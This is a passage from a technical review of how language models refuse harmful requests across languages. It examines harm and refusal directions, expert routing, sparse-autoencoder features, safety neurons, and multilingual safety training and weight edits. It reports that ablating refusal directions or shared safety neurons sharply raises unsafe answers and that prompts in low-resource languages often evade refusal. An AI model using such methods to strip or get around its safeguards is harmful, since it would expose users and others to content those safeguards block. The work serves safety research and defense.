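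The first conclusion seems right, but their further claim that the representation itself degrades in low-resource languages is less secure. They never trained a classifier on Amharic, so Qwen could represent harm in Amharic along a direction that the English classifier doesn't use. They also read activations from layer 13 of 28 for the easy prompts and layer 23 for the hard ones, because these layers worked best in English. Late layers may be more language-specific. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan identified a prompt's language from its activations with 40% accuracy at layer 11 and 96% by layer 18. Some of the collapse may therefore come from the later layer rather than the harder prompts.

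Translation is another possible cause. Balani and Panda checked it by translating the prompts back into English and measuring character overlap with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68 out of 100, but AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. This control is useful, but it misses one kind of error that is especially likely with XSTest. If a translator renders "kill a process" with a verb that means only killing a living thing, the safe prompt becomes strange or alarming but may still translate back perfectly.

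They also tested whether the loss comes from tokenizers, which split words in some languages into many more pieces. Qwen needs about eight tokens per English word for Telugu and one for Mandarin. Languages with more tokens tended to lose more AUC, and once the analysis accounted for token counts, the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant. But Hindi lost much less AUC than Amharic, even though it needs about as many tokens. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of tokenization and resource level.

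The studies also use "low-resource" for different languages. Yoruba is the only one that appears in both the lowest group of Aziz and colleagues and the lowest tier of *Minionese*, which places Swahili one tier higher. A harm signal could be present but too low in Swahili and absent in Zulu without any contradiction. For the languages where results do conflict, four differences in method could explain it:

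| | Harmless prompts | Classifier or direction from | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Alpaca | ten high-resource languages | middle |
| *Minionese* | matched to the harmful prompts | the target language itself | all, with the collapse in late layers |
| Balani and Panda | Alpaca, or safe prompts that sound dangerous | English | middle for easy prompts, late for hard ones |

The fourth difference is the translator. *Minionese* and Aziz and colleagues used Google Translate, while Balani and Panda used a small open model. In Yoruba, for example, the pooled direction may separate the prompts in middle layers partly by their style. *Minionese* may find nothing in late layers because its matched pairs remove that cue, or because the model no longer represents harm there. Training classifiers on matched Yoruba pairs at the middle layers would help distinguish these explanations.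 The results from Oppong and colleagues add little to this dispute because their low retained components may come from mismatched safe prompts.

The explanation may also depend on the model. In Gemma, adding the direction nearly always produces a refusal, so better calibration would probably fix most of the remaining failures. In Qwen and Llama, many failures remain even when the classifier correctly labels the prompt as harmful, so calibration alone would not be enough.

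### Curved clusters and nonlinear causes

Under every explanation so far, refusal depends on position along straight directions. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* that refusal is nonlinear. They studied six models with up to about 3 billion parameters, two each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families. They ran AdvBench and Alpaca prompts through each model and recorded the residual stream at the last token, after the attention and multilayer perceptron parts of every layer.

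They then reduced the activations to a few dimensions in three ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions along which activations vary most. The other two methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear and try to keep neighboring points together. To measure how well harmful and harmless prompts separated afterwards, the group used the generalized discrimination value. For two groups in $D$ dimensions, after rescaling each dimension, it is

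$$\text{GDV} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left[\frac{\bar d_{\text{harmful}} + \bar d_{\text{harmless}}}{2} - \bar d_{\text{between}}\right]$$

where the first two distances are averages within each group and the third is the average between them. A value of 0 means complete overlap, and −1 means very strong separation. The best values across layers were:

| Model | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
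| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.45 | −0.62 | −0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | −0.46 | −0.73 | −0.87 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | −0.44 | −0.71 | −0.89 |
| Bloom-560M | −0.41 | −0.60 | −0.65 |
| Bloom-3B | −0.40 | −0.63 | −0.66 |

The nonlinear methods separated harmful from harmless prompts better than PCA did in every model. Some plots also showed smaller clusters within the harmful or harmless prompts. With PCA, separation peaked in the first few layers in the Qwen models, peaked around the fifth and sixth layers in the Bloom models before weakening, and grew gradually with depth in the Llama models. Hildebrandt and colleagues conclude that refusal is nonlinear, multidimensional and dependent on the model's architecture.

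The comparison doesn't support the first part of that conclusion. t-SNE and UMAP pull neighboring points together, so they tend to produce compact clusters even from two round clouds with a flat boundary between them. PCA ignores the labels, so it may discard the direction that best separates the groups. A fair linear baseline would be a linear classifier trained on the full activations. As described earlier, such classifiers distinguish AdvBench from Alpaca with about 99% accuracy in larger models, which leaves little for nonlinear structure to explain.

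The shape of a plot is also weak evidence of the rule the model uses to refuse. Suppose harmful prompts lie on an arc at $(6, -3)$, $(8, 0)$ and $(6, 3)$, where the second coordinate tracks topic, and the model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 5. This rule is linear even though the prompts lie on a curve. Conversely, the model in the first section's example followed a nonlinear rule, refusing only when $u > 5$ and $w > 3$, yet the harmful and harmless prompts separated along a straight line.

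The study also did not check which prompts the models refused, and it ran no interventions. It labeled prompts as harmful or harmless, so its clusters may reflect harm, topic or style rather than refusal. In Qwen2-0.5B, PCA separated the two groups best in the first layer, where the separation is more likely to come from differences in wording than from a decision to refuse.

Causal evidence for nonlinear structure requires intervening on it and comparing the effect with that of a linear intervention. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, found that changing a learned nonlinear feature strongly affected refusal in two models, while changing a linear feature trained in the same way had almost no effect. This is better evidence that nonlinear structure can matter. However, standard linear interventions also affected refusal in these models, and changing a flexible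 learned feature may affect refusal through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Neither study compared languages. *Minionese* did, but it used only linear methods and lists possible nonlinear mechanisms among its limitations. A multilingual test would need to distinguish curvature from different thresholds. In the invented scores above, a score of 3 belongs to a harmless prompt in English and a harmful one in language B, so no single threshold classifies the pooled prompts perfectly. A flexible classifier that recognized the language could, even if refusal within each language depended on a straight direction. The test should therefore compare the flexible classifier with a linear one that has a separate threshold for each language, then use an intervention to check whether any remaining nonlinear structure affects refusal.

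## Testing for parts of refusal that belong to one language

Thresholds and curved boundaries describe how refusal depends on an activation, but not which parts of the model produce that activation. Those parts could differ between languages even if the refusal direction is the same. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's component along $\hat r$ exceeds 2. One part of the model adds $3\hat r$ on harmful English prompts, and a different part adds $3\hat r$ on harmful Tamil prompts. The difference in means is $3\hat r$ in both languages, and ablating that direction ends refusal in both. But disabling the Tamil part ends refusal only in Tamil. If training had left that part weaker, adding only $\hat r$, the model would refuse harmful prompts in English but answer them in Tamil.

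A language-specific part of refusal is a feature, neuron, attention head or expert that affects refusal in one language and not in another. To show that one exists, researchers must disable or strengthen it and measure refusal in at least two languages, each with enough refusals for a drop to be visible. Changing the same number of randomly chosen parts should have little effect. Researchers must also test harmless prompts, because changing a part that the model needs for writing Tamil will also change its replies to harmful Tamil prompts. Each study in this section runs only part of this test.

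### Detecting harm and writing refusals in Sarvam-30B

In most transformers, every token passes through the same multilayer perceptron at a given layer. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many smaller networks at each layer, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. English and Tamil prompts may pass through different experts, which makes these models good candidates for finding language-specific parts of refusal.

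Kompella and Mahajan studied Sarvam-30B, which has 18 mixture-of-experts layers with 128 experts each, six of them active for any token. It is a reasoning model, so it writes out reasoning steps before it answers. They used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a matched harmless request, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

At layer 11, the harm directions of the different languages were almost parallel, with an average cosine of 0.95 between two Indic languages and 0.90 between English and an Indic one. Because every harmful prompt has a matching harmless one, shared topic and style should inflate these figures less than they do in PolyRefuse. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful Indic prompts it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction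 of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts. Adding the harm direction in a single forward pass made refusal words more likely at layer 10, but the effect disappeared by the last layer.

The refused-minus-answered direction comes from the point in the reply where the model gives its verdict. It stayed nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with cosines no larger than about 0.10. At layer 11, the cosine ranged from 0.04 in English to 0.15 in Tamil. The change that accompanies refusal was concentrated late in the model, growing in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in its middle layers, in much the same way in every language, and writes the refusal in its last layers. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness is separate from refusal.

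Some of the angle between the two directions may arise because the harm direction comes from the prompt and the refused-minus-answered direction comes from the reply. Adding the refused-minus-answered direction produced a refusal in at most one of five attempts, which fails the usual test for a refusal direction. The paper compares harm directions between languages but not the late changes that accompany refusal, so we don't know whether those changes are parallel across languages. That is the most important geometric question for a language-specific account.

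### Which experts respond to harm in each language

The main evidence for language-specific parts of refusal in Sarvam-30B comes from its routing. Kompella and Mahajan recorded how much each prompt used each expert at each layer. For each layer and language, they listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether the prompt was harmful. They then compared each Indic list with the English one using Jaccard similarity (the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one).

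At layer 11, the average similarity was 0.43, and English shared five to seven experts with each Indic language. Two lists of ten that share six experts have a similarity of $6/14 \approx 0.43$. At layer 18, the last layer, the average was 0.027, with zero to two shared experts. Two random lists of ten from 128 experts would share $10 \times 10/128 \approx 0.8$ on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.04, so the lists at this layer overlap no more than random ones would. Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this may be why refusal can fail in one language while it works in another.

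But similarity at chance level can also mean that the lists are mostly noise. With 200 prompts per language, the correlation between harm and the use of an unrelated expert has a standard error of about 0.07, so among 128 such experts we would expect ten to have correlations above 0.12 in absolute value. If no expert at layer 18 responds to harm reliably, each language's list will be close to random, and two lists made from different English prompts would hardly overlap either. We need that English comparison as a baseline. As a different control, Kompella and Mahajan tested whether the experts that distinguish categories of harm are the same across languages. The overlap was still 0.117 at layer 18, about three times the chance level. So late routing retains some structure that the languages share, but this doesn't show that the lists for harm are reliable within any one language.

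Another of their results makes the routing explanation less likely. They attributed the last layer's push toward refusal largely to a shared expert, which processes every token in every language. The router does not choose that expert, so differences in routing at layer 18 cannot involve it. Some experts at layers 15 and 16 also contributed.

When Sarvam-30B responds to an Indic prompt, 90% to 95% of the characters in its deliberation are plain Latin script, and by layer 9 its activations already favor English safety words such as "harmful". The expert lists describe use per prompt. If Kompella and Mahajan recorded that use while the model read the request, the experts active during the mostly English deliberation could overlap across languages far more than the listed experts do. A reasoning model like this may also rely on English more than a model that answers directly in Tamil.

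Part of the account carries over to Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model that Kompella and Mahajan ran without reasoning. It answered 28% of the harmful Indic prompts and 7% of the English ones. As in Sarvam-30B, expert overlap peaked in the middle of the network and fell to chance by the end, and a late expert layer pushed toward refusal while an attention layer pushed against it. But they describe the perpendicular geometry as specific to Sarvam-30B, as is the strength of their best intervention. In Sarvam-30B, halving the output of the last attention layer turned 54% of the answered harmful prompts into refusals, with little loss of fluency. In Qwen, the best intervention on the late expert layers raised refusal by 24 percentage points, to 59%, and stronger versions made the text incoherent.

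All the evidence about experts and languages is correlational. Nobody has disabled the experts on the Tamil list and checked whether refusal falls in Tamil but not in English.

### Features that predict refusal in one language

Joad and colleagues used sparse-autoencoder features to compare kinds of refusal, and a similar search can be done across languages in ordinary transformers. One informal forum report describes a feature in the small model Gemma-2-2B that is more active when the model refuses in English and less active when it refuses in Japanese. The one-sided p-value was 0.014 in English and 0.999 in Japanese. The Japanese value is equivalent to about 0.001 in a test for the opposite relationship.

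This looks like strong evidence until we count the features. The search covered about 16,000 of them. If none had any real relationship with refusal, roughly

$$16{,}000 \times 0.014 \times 0.001 \approx 0.2$$

would show a reversal at least this extreme in Japanese by chance. The report also tested Spanish and Dutch, which brings the expected number to about 0.7. A single example is therefore close to what chance would produce. It also came from replies cut off after 30 tokens, which may end before a politely worded Japanese refusal reaches its point, and from correlations without any intervention. The same report found that dozens of features that predict refusal in English predict it less well elsewhere, but we would expect that of any features picked for doing well in English.

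In a larger study, *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) examined every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in eight languages. For each language and layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful reply and the five that best predicted a harmless one. Languages shared almost none of these features in early layers and more in middle layers. The models differed in late layers. The similarity between the Arabic and Russian lists of harm features reached 0.515 in Qwen, while no pair of languages in Llama exceeded 0.081. English stood apart from the other languages in the late layers of all three models, which is surprising given how well the English refusal direction transfers.

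The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, mainly because the lists are so short. A list of five features leaves out nearly everything that affects refusal, and a small change in ranking can replace most of it. An autoencoder can also split one concept into several similar features, so two languages may have different features on their lists that point in almost the same direction. But when Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared the features' directions, English still had low similarity to the other languages, at most 0.25 in late layers.

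Their interventions show that a change in safety scores isn't enough to identify a safety feature. At layer 19, they removed the features that predicted harmless replies in Vietnamese and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. The share of harmful replies fell by 2 to 6 percentage points in the three models. In Qwen, where the Vietnamese and Chinese features were very similar, the share of lines written in Vietnamese also fell by 61 percentage points, and only 64% of the replies remained highly fluent. In Llama, where the features had little in common, almost every reply stayed in Vietnamese. So some features that predict safety in Qwen also seem to help determine the language of the reply. But each experiment measured the effect in one language, so none shows that a feature affects refusal only in that language.

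### Suppressing the neurons that languages share

Two studies with overlapping teams come closer to a causal test. Both identified safety neurons for each language and set them to zero, then zeroed only the neurons shared across languages.

Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, ranked the outputs of feed-forward layers by how differently they respond to harmful and harmless prompts, and took the top 5,000 in each of six languages, from English to Bengali. About a fifth of them in Qwen3-8B, and a quarter in Llama-3.1-8B, were on all six lists. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked at attention layers instead. They chose neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones, and counted a language's neurons as shared if they were also on the English list. The table shows how much suppression raised the rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail,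 in percentage points:

| | Model | Each language's full set | Shared neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | +60.4 | +52.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | +49.9 | +45.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | +32.6 | +11.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | +36.0 | +5.7 |

Random sets of the same size changed the rate by less than 3 points in both studies. In the first study, the shared neurons produced about 90% of the full effect. In the second, they produced between a sixth and just over a third of it, although Zhang and colleagues describe the shared and full effects as comparable. These ratios for the second study are approximate because only its full-set averages include English. The gap between the studies may arise because safety neurons in attention layers are more language-specific than those in feed-forward layers, or because the studies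 used different rules to select neurons.

The 90% figure is good evidence that some neurons matter for safety in all six languages, but weak evidence about what belongs to only one. Xie and colleagues did not separately suppress the four-fifths of each language's list that isn't shared by all six. If refusal collapses once enough safety neurons are gone, suppressing only those neurons might cause a similar collapse, so the figure doesn't show that they contribute only 10%. Neurons that make the top 5,000 in all six languages are also probably among the strongest in each, so suppressing the top 1,000 from a single language might have worked just as well.

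The missing experiment is to suppress the neurons that Korean shares with no other language, then test refusal in Korean and in Thai. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* makes a similar comparison between kinds of refusal rather than languages. It sorts attention heads into those shared between kinds and those specific to one, then ablates them alongside random heads.

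### Training in one language

If refusal had no language-specific parts, we might expect a model that learns to refuse in English to refuse everywhere. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this in 12 European languages. They started from versions of Llama 8B and 70B whose refusal other developers had already removed by ablating the refusal direction. They then trained the models on RefusEU, a dataset that pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal and a harmful answer, using direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely. The table gives the percentage of harmful test prompts that received a harmful answer:

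| Training languages | Training examples | 8B, all languages | 70B, all languages | 70B, Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4 | 67.9 | 73.3 |
| English | 2,889 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 19.8 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training is not enough to make models safe in other languages. This is true of the 70B model, which almost never gave harmful answers in English after English training but still gave them to 20% of the Slovenian prompts and 14% of the Slovak ones. Training on all 12 languages nearly eliminated both gaps. However, that training set was 12 times as large, so some of the improvement may come from the additional examples rather than the additional languages.

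The 8B results suggest the opposite. Training on English did better on average than training on all 12 languages, contrary to the paper's summary, and left the model with fewer harmful answers than the original Llama 8B (10.3%). But in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share of replies in the prompt's language fell by nearly 40%. Many of the refusals to these prompts were presumably in English, which is safe but not much use to someone who doesn't read English. Because the preferred response in every training example is a refusal, the low rate of harmful answers could also partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

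The 8B model was also trained in each language separately, with the same number of examples each time, so unequal data can't explain the differences. After training in English, 6% of its answers in Latvian were harmful, slightly fewer than the 8% after training in Latvian. But after training in Latvian, 35% of its answers in English were harmful. The effect of training therefore depends heavily on the source language, and refusing in Latvian doesn't seem to require anything that only Latvian examples can teach. Training transferred better between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese.

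Zhang and colleagues found less stable results when they trained only on high-resource data. The rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail fell from 31% to 11% in Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 11% to 23% in Gemma-2-9B. When they trained Llama on several languages but not Bengali, its rate of unsafe answers to Bengali prompts still fell, from 66–73% to 13–15% on two benchmarks.

These training experiments can't confirm or refute the claim that one direction works in every language. An ablation experiment tests whether refusal in two languages depends on the same direction in a finished model, while a training experiment tests whether what a model learns from one language affects its behavior in another. Either kind of transfer can occur without the other. For example, training on English examples might make a model activate a shared refusal direction more strongly when it recognizes a harmful English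 request, but leave its response to Slovenian requests unchanged. Ablating the direction would then end refusal in both languages, even though the training had not transferred. Training on English examples might also make the model more likely to open any reply with an apology, which would raise refusal in every language even if each had its own refusal direction.

The RefusEU experiments measured replies, not activations, so they don't show which of these happened. Extracting refusal directions before and after training in one language would help show this. If English training restored the direction that ablation had removed, and the activations for harmful Slovenian prompts lay only a short way along it, the 70B model's failures in Slovenian would be due to calibration rather than to separate parts of refusal for each language.

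### Edits aimed at particular languages

Some defensive methods change only the parts of a model that seem important for a given language. *Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) selects the attention heads that help most with ordinary tasks in that language, such as naming capitals or antonyms. It also fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model. The subtraction applies only to the output weights of the selected heads, about 3% of the model's parameters. In tests on four models and 12 languages, unsafe answers to MultiJail prompts fell by 40% to 60% in high-resource languages and by 15% to 30% in low-resource ones.

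The selection method finds heads that help the model work in a given language, such as Bengali. It doesn't measure refusal, so the selected heads may not contain that language's refusal mechanism. Editing the Bengali heads may reduce harmful content simply because every Bengali answer passes through them. Banerjee and colleagues also built a version that edits one common set of heads, those that rank highly in at least 75% of the languages. Compared with the unedited models, this version lowered the rate of unsafe answers in 84 of the 96 combinations of model, language and benchmark, and raised it in five, all in Phi-3.5. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't require language-specific heads. Showing that the Bengali heads matter especially for Bengali would require editing them and testing the model in German as well.

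The weight edits of Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, start from the opposite idea, that English safety machinery can serve other languages. Their lists of safety neurons overlapped more among high-resource languages than among low-resource ones. Amplifying the English neurons made several languages safer, but by very different amounts. They therefore looked for a change to the neurons' input weights, $\Delta W$, that would make harmful prompts in low-resource languages activate the neurons as their English versions do. With $X_{\text{low}}$ the inputs from those harmful prompts, $X_{\text{safe}}$ the inputs from harmless ones and $D$ the gap to the English activations, they minimize

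$$\lVert X_{\text{low}}\Delta W - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\lVert X_{\text{safe}}\Delta W\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2$$

The first term closes the gap, the second protects harmless prompts, and the third keeps the change small. The method also limits the rank of $\Delta W$, the number of independent directions the change can use.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the edit reduced unsafe answers to 313 harmful prompts from 98 to 60 in Bengali and from 39 to 9 in Japanese. It worked less reliably in Llama-3.2-3B, where unsafe answers fell from 110 to 65 in Bengali but rose from 39 to 46 in Hebrew. Neurons identified in English can apparently contribute to refusal in low-resource languages once their activations are adjusted. This fits the calibration account from the previous section at least as well as it fits separate refusal mechanisms. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edit also reduced unsafe answers in English,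 which it was not meant to repair, from 16 to 3.

In Llama-3.2-1B, a rank-4 correction worked about as well as a rank-512 one, with unsafe answer rates of 15.4% and 16.2%, respectively. This suggests that a useful correction needs few dimensions. Refusal itself could still have many more, because a small correction may be enough to trigger a complicated mechanism that already exists.

Whole layers may also work across languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes a method by Shin and Hwang that copies safety-critical layers from a model well trained for safety in a high-resource language into one specialized for a low-resource language. The second model becomes safer on MultiJail and keeps its performance on general benchmarks. The safety gain would be hard to achieve if the copied layers could produce refusals only in their original language.

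Languages may also share parts of refusal to different degrees. In models that process images as well as text, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) transferred safety neurons from German and Chinese to other languages. Both sets reduced unsafe answers, sometimes by more than the target language's own neurons did, but the German neurons worked better than the Chinese ones for French and Spanish. Several related languages could therefore share a part of refusal that other languages lack. Experiments that compare English with only one other language would not detect this.
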